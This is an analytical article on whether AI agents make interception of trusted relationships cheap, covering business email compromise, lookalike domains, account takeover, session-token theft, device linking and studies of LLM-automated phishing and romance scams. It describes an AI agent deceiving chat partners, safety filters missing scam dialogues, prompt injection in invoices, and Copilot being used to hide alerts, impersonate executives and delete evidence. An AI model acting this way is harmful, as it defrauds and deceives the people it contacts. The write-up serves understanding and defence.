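# AI agents that intercept trusted relationships: threat models and the limits of existing defences

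## What a trusted relationship is and what it means to intercept one

In communications security, interception means placing a hidden third party between two others so that their messages pass through it. The third party can read and change those messages. On a network this is called a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the intruder tampers with, for example, the connection between a browser and a bank. An intruder can also intercept messages between two people who know each other, but then has to keep up a conversation as well as a connection. Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday (2026) argue in *The End of Trust* that an AI agent can now do this, and they call such an agent the Infinite Impostor.

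In an invented example, a small food company has bought cardboard packaging from the same supplier for six years. They have exchanged several hundred emails, including orders, delivery dates, an argument about damp pallets and monthly invoices. A week before a $40,000 payment is due, the food company's bookkeeper receives a message with the same subject line as the last invoice. It gives new bank details and asks the company to use them from the next payment on.

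Suppliers do change banks, so the request may be genuine. But such requests are also common in business email compromise, a fraud that uses a real or imitated business email account, usually to redirect a payment. The first example on the FBI's page *Business email compromise* is an invoice from a regular vendor with an updated mailing address. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims filed 24,768 complaints of this kind in 2025 and reported losses of about $3.05 billion, more than for any other category except investment fraud. The category includes both crude fakes and long intrusions, so the figures don't measure how often someone intercepts a live relationship.

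### Endpoints, channels and trust

An endpoint is a person, account, device or program at either end of an exchange. The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the US standards agency, applies the word only to devices. That is too narrow for this subject because a bookkeeper, her mail account and her laptop are separate endpoints, and an intruder may control one without the others. The channel is what the endpoints use to exchange messages, such as an email thread, a call or a software connection.

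Most philosophers treat trust as a kind of reliance in which the person who trusts accepts some vulnerability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. It usually has a limited object, in the form "A trusts B to do X". The customer trusts the supplier to send sound boxes and give honest payment details, but may not trust it to deliver on time. In the fraudulent versions of the case, this trust is well placed because the supplier is honest. The customer's mistake is to believe that the message came from the supplier.

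The bookkeeper has to check three things: who sent the message (authentication), whether anyone has changed it since (integrity), and whether the rules permit the requested act (authorisation). Here, authorisation depends on whether an email is enough to change where the money goes. A message can pass the first two checks and fail the third, for instance when a junior clerk at the supplier sends new bank details without the authority to do so.

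Authentication, as NIST defines it, shows only that someone possesses and controls an authenticator, such as a password or a device, that belongs to a particular account. That person is normally the right one, but could be a thief who has both the password and the device.

### Keys, sessions and agents

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many systems give each party a matching pair of keys, a public key that anyone can have and a private key that stays with its owner. If the customer encrypts a message with the supplier's public key, only the supplier's private key will open it. The supplier can also use the private key to add a digital signature to a message, which the customer checks with the public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

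All this depends on the customer having the right public key. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) describes how a man in the middle can attack two parties who set up a shared key without checking where the data comes from. The attacker blocks their direct contact, poses as each of them to the other, agrees a separate key with each, and secretly acts as a go-between. Both connections are properly encrypted, but each party is connected to the attacker instead of the intended partner.

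In ordinary business email, the supplier's identity often depends on something simpler, the login to its mail account. The login opens a session, during which the user's browser presents a secret tied to that login and the service accepts it in place of the password. Multi-factor authentication strengthens the login by requiring at least two of three types of proof: something the user knows, has or is. It does not by itself protect the session that follows. NIST defines a session hijack as an attack in which the intruder gets between the two sides after they have successfully authenticated.

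A language model is a program that generates text using patterns learned from a very large body of text. A language-model agent connects a model to tools, such as a mailbox or a payment system, and lets it carry out a task of many steps without a person approving each one. The model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as the same kind of text, and it does not reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in an email, document or web page so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In the packaging case, an agent can therefore be the intruder, or it can be the customer's own assistant, following an instruction that an intruder has planted in an invoice.

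### Four explanations for one message

Suppose the new bank details are false. The simplest explanation is that a stranger registered a web domain one letter away from the supplier's and wrote from there. The stranger controls nothing that belongs to either party. The customer sees an address that looks familiar, and the supplier notices nothing until the payment is late. Kroll's *The Industrialized Fraud Hiding in Plain Sight* reports that the town of Surfside Beach, South Carolina, lost $545,000 this way after receiving one email from a lookalike domain with instructions to switch a payment from cheque to electronic transfer.

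An account takeover puts the intruder inside the supplier's real account, where they can write from the correct address and quote old messages. Replying to ask whether the change is genuine sends the question to the intruder. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack from a hijacked work account in which the intruder answered recipients who had doubts, then deleted every trace of the fraudulent email from the owner's mailbox.

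A takeover may not require a persuasive message. In Baltimore in 2025, a fraudster got into a vendor's account on the city's supplier platform, replaced the vendor's bank with another, and received two payments. The city recovered the payment of over $721,000 but not the one of over $803,000, according to PYMNTS's *Baltimore Loses Over $803,000 to Fraud Involving Vendor Payments*. The platform accepted a change of bank from whoever controlled the account, so it treated authentication as authorisation.

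In a relay, the supplier and the customer both keep writing, and the intruder passes their genuine messages back and forth. The intruder needs control in both directions, and might get it by holding both mail accounts or by drawing each side into writing to a lookalike of the other. If a suspicious bookkeeper asked what happened with the damp pallets, the real supplier would answer correctly. The exchange could contain nothing false for months before one message carries a different account number.

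The remaining possibility is that the intruder changes messages in transit. The supplier and the customer still write to each other's real email accounts, but the intruder controls some point along the way, such as a mail server, and edits the messages that pass through it. The supplier's sent folder then shows one bank account number and the customer's inbox shows another. Comparing the two copies would reveal the fraud at once, but nobody does that in the normal course of business.

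| Explanation | What the customer sees | What the supplier sees | What the intruder must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger posing as the supplier | A familiar name on a slightly wrong address | Nothing, until the payment fails to arrive | Only an address of the intruder's own |
| Takeover of the supplier's account | The right address and the real history | Perhaps an odd sent message or a login alert, unless the intruder removes it | The supplier's account or an open session in it |
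| Relay between both sides | A supplier who answers every question correctly | A customer who behaves normally | The path of messages in both directions |
| Change in transit | A genuine message with one false detail | Its own message, correct in the sent folder | A point that the message passes through |

Real frauds mix these categories. In *Business Email Compromise*, the lender FCSAmerica warns its customers about a fraudster who takes over a mailbox, intercepts the genuine bills leaving it, changes the payment instructions and sends the bills on to the person who expects them. That is a takeover used to make a change in transit. The categories overlap because "takeover" describes what the intruder controls, while "relay" and "change in transit" describe what happens to the messages. Shirey's definition of a man-in-the-middle attack combines relay and alteration, since the attacker intercepts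 data and selectively modifies it to pose as someone else. Separating the two helps when judging defences. For example, a signature check can expose an edited invoice, but it can't detect that an intruder has read and forwarded an unaltered one.

### First contact and continuing contact

Six years ago, the customer looked the supplier up in the company register, phoned its office, and placed a small order before a large one. It has done none of this since, and it would be odd if it had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, past a certain point, the more someone monitors another person, the less they trust them. Phoning about every invoice would take staff time and treat an old partner as a stranger.

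Some experimental evidence suggests that familiarity lowers people's guard. *Social Phishing* describes a 2005 experiment in which researchers at Indiana University sent students a message leading to a site that asked for their university password. The site's web address plainly did not belong to the university. When the message appeared to come from a friend, 72% of the students entered a valid password, compared with 16% when it came from a stranger with a university address. The students were 18 to 24, and the experiment is two decades old. The researchers also varied only the apparent sender and did not break into an existing conversation. It is reasonable to guess that a familiar thread would lower people's guard further, but this experiment did not test that.

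Whether the recipient expects a message seems to matter, as well as whether they know the sender. Zinaida Benenson, Freya Gassmann and Robert Landwirth sent more than 1,200 students a message from a non-existent person with a link to party pictures, and later asked those who clicked why they did. The most common reason was curiosity (34%), followed by the message fitting what the recipient expected (27%), according to the abstract that Schneier (2017) reproduces in *Spear Phishing Attacks*. A customer would strongly expect a monthly invoice from a regular supplier.

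Software also applies less scrutiny to established relationships. Many services use a first-contact check, which runs when someone creates an account or an unknown party first gets in touch. Zafar and colleagues object that an account that passes such a check keeps its verified status indefinitely, even if someone else later takes it over. Mail filters have a similar weakness. Ho and colleagues examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent in 2018, and identified 1,902 phishing emails from 154 hijacked work accounts. They point out that an attacker using such an account benefits from the trust that both recipients and conventional email protection systems already place in it. Their data are only indirectly relevant to the packaging case, because nearly all the phishing emails contained malicious links and very few asked for a payment.

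Some software, though, can reasonably accept a claim of identity without proof. Shirey describes protocols in which both sides take this "leap of faith" at first contact. If nobody attacks then, the later steps are safe from a man in the middle. If somebody does, a well-designed protocol forces the attacker to stay in the middle of every later exchange, because otherwise one of the honest parties can detect the attack. By contrast, the customer's phone call six years ago established that the supplier was a real company but left no key or other token to tie this week's email to that company.

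### When an intermediary is an intruder

Many honest third parties read other people's messages and change them. Suppose the supplier and the customer share no language and hire an interpreter. The interpreter replaces every word, so the messages lose their integrity in the literal sense. Neither side minds, because both know about the interpreter and want the meaning carried across. NIST's rules for checking identity allow for such a person, a "process assistant" who may translate but takes no part in the decision. If a rival firm then pays the interpreter to alter the prices slightly, the two clients can still see the interpreter, but they cannot see that the interpreter also works for the rival.

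The opposite case is a secretary at a packaging firm who answers the owner's mail in the owner's name. The customer believes the replies come from the owner and has not consented to any other arrangement. Yet it would be strange to call this interception, because the owner is entitled to decide who writes on the firm's behalf, and the firm stands behind what the secretary sends. A customer who felt misled would have a complaint against the owner. But if the secretary sends out a private account number in place of the firm's, the secretary becomes an intruder with that message, even though their desk and password are the same as before, because the owner's permission to answer mail did not cover substituting the account number.

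An AI assistant that drafts replies seems easy to classify when the bookkeeper has agreed to it, reads each draft and presses "send". The case gets harder as the assistant begins to send routine replies unread, without the supplier knowing. By the standard that clears the secretary, this is still not interception, so long as the customer's company has authorised replies of that sort. Suppose a prompt injection then arrives in an invoice, and the assistant starts copying the correspondence to an outsider. No new party has joined the thread and nobody has withdrawn consent. The only change is whose instructions determine the output, which is what "loyalty" has to mean when the intermediary is a program. Philosophers who separate trust from mere reliance would say that the bribed interpreter betrays two clients while the assistant only fails, as an alarm clock fails, but the bookkeeper's losses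 could be the same either way.

Concealment is the most natural test, but it is not enough alone. It would mean treating the secretary, who is hidden from the customer, as an intruder and overlooking the bribed interpreter, who sits in plain view. Consent is a better test, provided that it comes from the endpoint the intermediary acts for and covers the particular act. By this test, an intermediary is an intruder when it reads, passes on or changes messages beyond what that endpoint has agreed to, without the endpoint knowing. The relay in the packaging case is clearly an intruder, since it acts for neither side and has permission from neither. The test gives no clear answer when people consent to software by accepting terms they have not read. If the bookkeeper's company clicked through a clause that lets an assistant's provider keep and study its mail, people will disagree about whether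 the company agreed to anything, and therefore about whether the provider is an intruder.

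## The argument that AI agents make interception cheap

Zafar and colleagues give the job of running the relay in the packaging case to the Infinite Impostor, which they define as an AI agent that inserts itself as a hidden intermediary between two real people who already trust each other. In their illustration, Alice and Bob believe they are talking to each other, but each is talking to the agent's imitation of the other. The agent passes messages along, keeps the conversation coherent, and collects passwords, payment details and personal documents. Zafar and colleagues say the Impostor exploits the assumption that a familiar identity means a familiar person, whereas a man-in-the-middle attack on a network exploits weak cryptography.

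The definition combines two activities: relaying genuine messages and imitating the people who send them. Relaying takes no skill at deception, and a simple forwarding program could have done it long before language models existed. The agent imitates someone only when it changes a message or writes one of its own. If agents make interception cheaper, most of the saving must therefore come from reading the threads, working out which ones are worth money, and writing a few false messages in the right voice.

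### The premises

Zafar and colleagues don't number their premises, but their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Convincing deception used to take skilled human labour for every target, so attackers had to choose between deceiving a few people well and many people badly.
2. Defences relied on that cost, often without anyone saying so.
3. AI agents remove it.
4. An attacker who takes over an existing relationship does not have to build trust.
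5. So interception becomes both targeted and common.

They call the choice in premise 1 the fidelity-scale trade-off. A careful fraud could take weeks of research into one person's contacts and habits, and each further target required about as much work. In their account, an agent gathers public data, profiles the target, builds a persona, holds the conversation, extracts money or information, and uses the results to improve the next attempt. The work needed for each further target then approaches zero. They conclude that detection cannot keep up, that authentication cannot expose a relay between two genuine people, and that systems should instead limit the damage any one exchange can do.

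The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. The argument also has a gap, because none of its premises is about how much money or effort it takes to get between Alice and Bob in the first place.

### Why convincing fraud used to be rare

The premise that cost limits targeted attacks is older than language models. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many users they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each user. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so must pick victims worth much more than average. Most people are not worth the effort, which helps explain why so many careless internet users come to no harm. Florêncio and Herley note in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning a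 million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth.

Zafar and colleagues also rely on a 2012 paper about advance-fee fraud, the emails that promise a share of a fortune in return for an upfront payment. They take it to show that scammers gave up plausibility for reach because nobody could mass-produce anything better. In that paper, *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley instead argues that a ridiculous story helps the scammer by putting off everyone but the most gullible, which reduces false positives (people who reply, take up time and never pay). According to the statistics blog StatsChat (2012), the scammer's largest cost is dealing with the people who answer the first email. On this account, a more convincing email could have left the scammer worse off, even if it had cost nothing to write.

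Read this way, Herley's paper supports the conclusion of Zafar and colleagues with a different argument. If the conversation after the first reply takes the most labour, a machine that can hold it with almost no labour removes the reason for telling crude stories, because the scammer can answer the doubters too. But in Herley's model, a tenfold fall in the density of victims can cut the number found a thousandfold, because the attacker wastes effort on the wrong people. Relationships in which a large payment is about to go out are also scarce. An agent inside a mailbox could identify them, but an agent working from public data mostly could not.

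There is some evidence that the work of tailoring messages also limited attackers who already controlled a trusted account. The intruders whom Ho and colleagues studied in 2018 had taken over real work accounts and could have searched them for details to use. Yet only 7% of the 180 incidents used content specific to the recipient or the organisation, and in only three did the intruder address recipients by name. More than 94% of the intruders wrote to over 100 people. Ho and colleagues infer that these attackers saw more value in reaching many people than in studying the mailbox, as one would expect if tailoring took time. They also suggest that sending hundreds of individual emails might have set off a spam filter. Their detector looks for messages with many recipients, so the data may miss intruders who emailed only a few people.

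### What automation has changed so far

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested automated spear phishing (phishing tailored to each recipient) on 7,741 employees of a German university. The software searched the web for each email address, summarised what it found, picked a plausible outside sender and wrote a message, at a cost of about three cents per email. Staff clicked the link in 10.0% of these emails, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by a language model and 4.1% for a generic one written by a person. A senior researcher who spent seven minutes on each target got clicks on 24 of 99 delivered emails.

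So the cost fell sharply, but much of the fidelity was lost too. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. In their experiment, 54% of recipients clicked whether human experts or software had written the message, against 12% in a control group. But they had only 101 participants across four groups, so a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. Zafar and colleagues cite the preprint of this study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), for the claim that an agent can work on thousands of targets in parallel. The preprint predicts that automated attacks will scale well, but an experiment of that size could not show it.

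Czybik and colleagues have stronger evidence on scale, but they tested a weaker attacker. They used small models on their own hardware and had to warn staff that a phishing exercise was coming, so they regard their click rates as a lower bound. Models have improved a great deal since both experiments, and the gap between software and a skilled person is probably smaller now.

The same experiment gives some support to the idea that defences relied on attacks being crude. The university trains its staff regularly, and two generic campaigns in 2024 drew clicks from 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients. A similar email in the new study drew 4.1%, perhaps because the training had worked, though holidays and unused accounts may also explain the drop. Personalised emails sent to the same workforce drew more than twice that rate. This fits the argument of Zafar and colleagues that training taught people to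 spot signs of cheap production, such as generic greetings and bad grammar. They also think callbacks worked because defeating them cost too much. It is harder to see why cheap text would weaken callbacks, since a call to the packaging supplier's old number still reaches the supplier, or digital signatures, which never depended on the attacker's labour costs.

A stranger's agent seems to lack accurate context about its target. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), language models wrote emails from people's public Instagram posts. Each email used only one or two real details about its target, and the models invented most of the other names and places. The researchers never sent the emails. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers saw simulated phishing emails with up to four levels of detail about their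 own jobs. With each added level, the odds that a worker would choose to open the link rose by 28%, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The workers knew that the emails were fake, so the study measured stated intentions rather than actual clicks.

An intruder in a real thread has the right details, such as the order numbers, the usual tone and the pallets. This is the best indirect reason to expect an agent to do better inside an existing relationship than outside one, but the advantage may not be automatic. In the German experiment, the people with the most public information were the least likely to click, apparently because the models paraphrased long profiles inaccurately. An agent working from six years of email, a much longer profile, could have the same problem.

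### A week of conversation

Phishing tests measure one click, but an Infinite Impostor may have to keep a conversation going for weeks. The closest evidence comes from romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend someone over weeks or months and then steer them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) examines whether software could do the befriending.

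In one study, researchers asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, models that are now several generations old. The other was a university employee with six hours of training. The agent delayed its replies, made small typing errors, split long messages and kept a summary of each day as its memory. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

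Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) installed the app for the agent and about four (18%) for the human partner. They also gave the agent a higher overall score on the trust questionnaire (p = 0.007). If people trusted the two kinds of partner equally, a difference in scores at least this large would occur in about seven of every thousand such experiments. This p-value does not apply to the difference in installations.

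The result is striking for such old models, but the comparison was uneven. The agent recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle app and used a different pretext. The human partners also lacked the months of practice a working scammer has. Most volunteers sent far more messages to the agent than to the human, and several praised the agent as an attentive listener. A few suspected it, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses. When the researchers revealed that one partner was software, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one.

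Gressel and colleagues also ran 250 synthetic romance-baiting dialogues through three safety filters that AI and technology companies offer to developers, and report that the filters correctly detected none of them. The filters flagged some conversations, 18.8% in one filter's case, but for the wrong reasons, such as treating a friendly joke about awkwardness as harassment. One of the three, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of a set of synthetic tax scams because it could recognise threats and urgent demands for money, which are absent from friendly small talk.

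Interviews by Gressel and colleagues give less support to the claim that agents have removed the cost of labour. They spoke to 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficked. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the early work of finding victims and winning their trust, nearly all of it scripted text. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily. Yet none described a scam that ran without people, mainly, they said, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. The gangs also kept the final stage, when the victim hands over money, for their most skilled staff. The researchers expect falling prices and police raids to push the early stages towards automation, but think people will still handle the last.

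None of this tests an Infinite Impostor. The romance-scam study and the spear-phishing experiments measure new trust, which a stranger has to win, rather than hijacked trust. An agent that can befriend a stranger can probably keep up a business correspondence, but posing as an invented freelancer is a different task from posing as a supplier whom the bookkeeper has known for six years. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), by Bethany and colleagues, comes closer. They sent about 9,000 university employees simulated lateral phishing, which imitates mail from a hijacked account inside the organisation. Czybik and colleagues report that emails written by a language model could match those written by people. But Bethany and colleagues used one-off messages from fixed templates, with no relay and no second person to deceive.

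### What cheaper labour does to the sums

Whether interception is profitable depends on the price of access, as the following example shows. All figures here are invented. Suppose that a successful fraud yields $2,000 and that one attempt in twenty succeeds, so an attempt yields $100 on average. An attacker who spends $200 of labour on each target loses an average of $100 per attempt, while one who spends $2 on an agent gains $98.

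Both of those attackers approach strangers. If getting into a real relationship costs another $150, each attempt by the agent costs $152 and, at the same success rate, loses $52 on average. To break even, the agent would have to succeed in 7.6% of attempts ($152 divided by $2,000).

| Invented case | Cost per target | Result at 5% success | Success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approaches a stranger | $200 | Loses $100 | 10% |
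| Agent approaches a stranger | $2 | Gains $98 | 0.1% |
| Person intercepts a relationship | $350 | Loses $250 | 17.5% |
| Agent intercepts a relationship | $152 | Loses $52 | 7.6% |
| Agent intercepts ten relationships through one break-in | $17 | Gains $83 | 0.85% |

Interception also has to do more than break even. An attacker who could make $98 by approaching a stranger would prefer interception only if it succeeded more than 12.5% of the time. In the Indiana experiment described earlier, a friend's name made students 4.5 times as likely to give up a password. The same multiple would raise a 5% success rate to 22.5%, well above that threshold. But real hijackers did far worse in the data of Ho and colleagues. Only 17 of the 154 hijacked accounts led to further hijackings that the researchers could trace. Among those 17, the median intruder gained one new account for every 542 colleagues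 contacted, and the best gained one for every 26. Neither study shows whether interception would succeed often enough, because both measured stolen passwords rather than diverted payments, and most of the hijackers sent generic messages.

The size of the payment matters even more. At $40,000, the sum in the packaging case, a person who spent $350 on labour and access would break even by succeeding less than 1% of the time. Interception on that scale could be profitable without AI, and the long record of business email compromise suggests that related frauds were. If agents change anything, they probably do so for smaller payments, such as deposits, small invoices and family loans, that were never worth a week of a criminal's time.

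### The cost of getting in

Zafar and colleagues say little about the $150. In their diagram the agent already sits between Alice and Bob, and the earlier steps are gathering public data and building personas, neither of which gives anyone control over a message's path. They mention in passing that intruders can compromise legitimate accounts. An agent that writes perfect English at three cents a message still can't read the bookkeeper's mail. If access stays expensive, cheaper conversation will mostly benefit people who defraud strangers.

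The best reply is that attackers can spread the cost of access over many targets. One supplier's mailbox may hold correspondence with dozens of customers, and the last line of the table divides the price of a single break-in among ten of them. Human intruders already worked in bulk, as the long recipient lists in the data of Ho and colleagues show, but they sent everyone much the same message. An agent could read every thread and tailor its approach to each one. Access may also get cheaper, because the tailored emails that steal passwords can themselves be automated. One account can also lead to others, as when the 17 hijackers who succeeded went on to take at least 23 more.

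This reply seems strong enough to support a weaker version of the conclusion. Sharing works only if a mailbox contains several relationships worth intercepting, and a full relay needs control of messages in both directions, which may mean a second break-in for each customer. On the evidence so far, the attack would scale about as far as account theft does, although Zafar and colleagues call it "infinitely scalable". Thieves would get a better return on each account than they used to.

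### The landlord and the tenant

Another problem is that the paper's main worked example contains no existing relationship to intercept. Alice is letting an apartment through an online platform and Bob is a prospective tenant. An agent copies both profiles, contacts each of them in the other's name, and collects identity documents, a deposit or a background-check fee from Bob. Zafar and colleagues say of this case that "the trust was real and the relationship was simply intercepted", but Alice and Bob have never met or exchanged a message, and the agent starts both conversations itself.

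A defender of the example could cite a distinction that Zafar and colleagues borrow from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Interpersonal trust exists between people who know each other, while systemic trust is confidence that an institution or mechanism works. Bob has no history with Alice, but he already trusted the platform, its reviews and its verification badges before the agent arrived. The agent hijacks existing trust in the sense that it exploits this confidence without having to earn it, and the example shows that an attacker can do so without breaking into anyone's account.

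That is a fair description of the fraud, but it stretches the definition, which requires two real individuals with an existing trust relationship. It also changes which defences apply, because the copied profiles in the rental case are new accounts making contact for the first time. A platform that compared new profiles with old ones, or checked who was behind them, would have a chance to stop the fraud. The bookkeeper's supplier, however, passed every such check six years ago. The paper mentions cases that fit its definition, including colleagues on a messaging platform and a vendor and client exchanging contract details, but it covers them in a single sentence and does not explain how the agent would get in.

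## How an intruder gets into an existing channel

Criminals and spies were getting into other people's conversations long before language models could. Their cases show how an intruder gains access, which Zafar and colleagues leave out. An intruder can write to both sides from lookalike addresses, take over one side's real account, link a hidden device to a messaging account, or control the path that a call or connection takes. These four methods differ in what the intruder can read, change and suppress, and in the traces they leave.

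### Lookalike addresses facing both sides

In 2019, a Chinese venture capital firm wired a thief $1 million in seed funding meant for an Israeli start-up. Ben David (2019), in *Incident Response Casefile*, describes the investigation by the security company Check Point. A few months before the payment, the attacker had noticed an email thread about the coming investment. The attacker then registered copies of the start-up's and the investor's domains, each with an extra "s" at the end, and emailed each side from the other's lookalike domain, using the original thread's subject line.

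From then on, both sides were writing to the attacker, who read each email, edited it if necessary, and forwarded it from the matching false domain. The attacker sent 18 emails to the investor and 14 to the start-up. When the start-up's chief executive and the investor's account manager arranged to meet in Shanghai, the attacker cancelled the meeting at the last moment, giving each of them a different excuse. Ben David thinks the fraud would probably have failed if they had met, because the changed bank details would have come up. The two sides discovered the theft only after the investor's bank queried the transfer and the start-up noticed that its money had not arrived. Even then, the attacker tried to steal another round of the investment.

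This case is very close to the Infinite Impostor, with a person doing the agent's job. It also supports the earlier point about large payments. Thirty-two emails is little work for $1 million, so an AI agent would not have saved this attacker much effort.

An attacker using lookalike addresses can read, change or withhold anything that either side sends to a false address, but sees nothing they send elsewhere. A new email to an address saved years ago would reach the real person, as would a phone call. The false addresses also stay in both mailboxes, where anyone who looks closely can find them.

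Check Point had more trouble finding out how the attacker had first seen the thread. The start-up's email host showed only the last five logins, all by the start-up's own employee, so an earlier break-in would not have appeared. The attacker had probably got into somebody's mailbox, though, because an outsider would not normally know about a private email thread. If so, the lookalike domains were useful only because of an earlier, more difficult intrusion.

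### Inside a real account

Norfund, a development investor owned by the Norwegian state, lost $10 million to fraud in March 2020. It had meant to lend the money to a microfinance institution in Cambodia. According to Norfund's *A serious case of fraud*, the fraudsters hacked one of its email accounts, learned about the loan, and manipulated the correspondence between lender and borrower over time. They also falsified documents and payment details. The money went to an account in Mexico whose holder had the same name as the Cambodian institution.

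Norfund (2020) says it sent the payment on 16 March and discovered the fraud on 30 April, when the fraudsters tried again. It blames the manipulated correspondence for much of the delay. Norwegian media reported at the time that the fraudsters had told the borrower, in Norfund's name, that the pandemic was holding up its loan. A borrower who believed this would have had no reason to ask where the money was. The security company Bitdefender says the attackers set up an account in the name of an employee who could authorise payments. So the fraudsters seem to have read messages through a real account and written from at least one imitation, which would also explain the Check Point case.

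The accounting firm PwC reviewed the fraud for Norfund's board and found several weaknesses, including that Norfund had been slow to introduce new security measures it had adopted.

Taking over a real account gives the intruder the whole mailbox, including years of old messages, and the owner's address to write from. The intruder can also hide replies and security alerts from the owner, because most email services let users create rules that automatically move, forward or delete incoming messages.

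Geronikolou (2024), in *Thread Hijacking*, describes an August 2024 case at a customer of the security company Darktrace. An employee's account received what looked like a reply in an earlier discussion of tax and payment details. A few hours later, someone logged in to the account from an unusual internet address and created a rule that moved certain messages to the archive folder and marked them as read. The customer's security team missed the warning because of a public holiday, but Darktrace's software disabled the account for 24 hours. Darktrace sells that software, so it had a reason to publish a success. Still, the case shows the two main traces of a takeover: an odd login and a rule the owner did not create. Recipients of the intruder's messages also keep their own copies, even if the intruder deletes the messages from the hijacked mailbox.

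Multi-factor authentication makes takeovers harder, but an intruder can get round many forms of it by stealing the session after login. The victim follows a link to a false page that passes everything they type to the real login service and sends back the service's responses, so everything the victim sees may be genuine except the web address. The victim enters a password and completes the second step, such as approving the login on a phone. The real service then issues a secret token for the session, and the intruder copies it as it passes through the false page. Security companies call this an adversary-in-the-middle proxy. It is a relay between a person and a login service rather than between two people.

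### Barracuda's staged attack

In August 2026, the email security company Barracuda published details of an attack it had staged to show what an intruder could do with the AI assistant in a hijacked mailbox. The assistant was Microsoft's Copilot, which can search a user's email and documents and draft messages. The attack was part of Barracuda's research for Black Hat, a security conference (Underhill, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*). The account below follows Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat*.

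The attackers started inside one employee's mailbox. They had Copilot create a rule that sent login alerts to the deleted items folder, then used Copilot to find out who ran the company and what the employee was discussing with them. One thread was with the chief executive. Copilot drafted a message to the chief executive in the employee's style, and the attackers added a link disguised as an invoice. The link led through an adversary-in-the-middle proxy. When the chief executive clicked the link, the attackers obtained the login details and session token they needed to get past multi-factor authentication.

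The attackers again hid the login alerts in the chief executive's mailbox and asked Copilot to summarise recent financial emails. Within seconds, it listed a transfer of $247,500 for a county contract that was awaiting final approval. Copilot then drafted an email to the finance team, in the chief executive's tone, asking them to change the recipient's bank details. The finance team made the change and sent the money to the attackers' account.

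The attackers had also created a rule that forwarded the finance team's replies to them and hid those replies from the chief executive. This let them answer any questions themselves until the payment went through. Afterwards, they used Copilot to find the emails connected with the fraud and deleted them.

Barracuda says the attack "is not fundamentally new" and that Copilot gave the attackers no new privileges, but let them use the access they already had faster, more effectively and at a larger scale. People directed the attack throughout, and Copilot carried out their requests. Barracuda did not report a comparison with attackers working without Copilot, so it is hard to say how much time Copilot saved. Barracuda also sells products that it says would have caught the attack.

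The step most relevant to the Infinite Impostor is probably the move from the employee to the chief executive, in which the attackers used one trusted relationship to get into a second account. If an agent could do this reliably, access would become easier to get. But one staged success doesn't show how often the step would work, and few of the real hijackers whom Ho and colleagues studied are known to have managed it. Barracuda's attackers also started with access to the first mailbox, because the company had covered that break-in in a separate exercise in June.

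The attack was also not a full relay, because the finance team was corresponding with an impostor while the chief executive knew nothing about the change. Such an attack is easier to arrange than the Check Point fraud, in which the attacker had to keep two people satisfied at once.

The idea goes back at least to August 2024, when Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, demonstrated it at Black Hat. He showed how someone in a hijacked account could use Copilot to imitate the owner's style and send malicious links to colleagues in bulk (Lazzaro, 2024, *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*). In another demonstration, the attacker needed no hijacked account, because Copilot picked up false bank details from an outsider's email. Lazzaro points out that these were proofs of concept, not evidence that criminals were widely using Copilot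 this way. The same caution applies to Barracuda's exercise, which went further by following a single fraud through to payment.

### A hidden extra device

Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, so only the devices at either end of a conversation can read the messages. Both apps also let people link a laptop or another device to their account, and each linked device can read the messages too. An intruder who links a device to someone else's account can therefore read that person's messages without breaking the encryption.

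*Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025) reports that several Russia-aligned groups linked their own devices to Signal users' accounts, often by getting the victim to scan a QR code disguised as a group invitation or a security alert. One group also helped Russian soldiers link the accounts on phones they had captured in Ukraine. Once an account was linked, every new message reached the owner and the intruder at the same time.

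Criminals used a similar method on WhatsApp. *GhostPairing Attacks*, by the security company Gen, describes a campaign first noticed in Czechia, in which victims received a short message from someone they knew, mentioning a photo. A false page then led them to approve a new device with a code that looked like a routine verification step. The intruders could send the same message to each victim's contacts, so the campaign spread through existing relationships. *WhatsApp Scam Hijacks Accounts via Linked Devices Feature* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another such scam, which also required no stolen passwords.

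Police also use device linking. *Using Device Linking to Eavesdrop on WhatsApp and Signal* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that Germany's customs office has linked its own computer to suspects' accounts, either by handling a suspect's phone or by intercepting verification codes.

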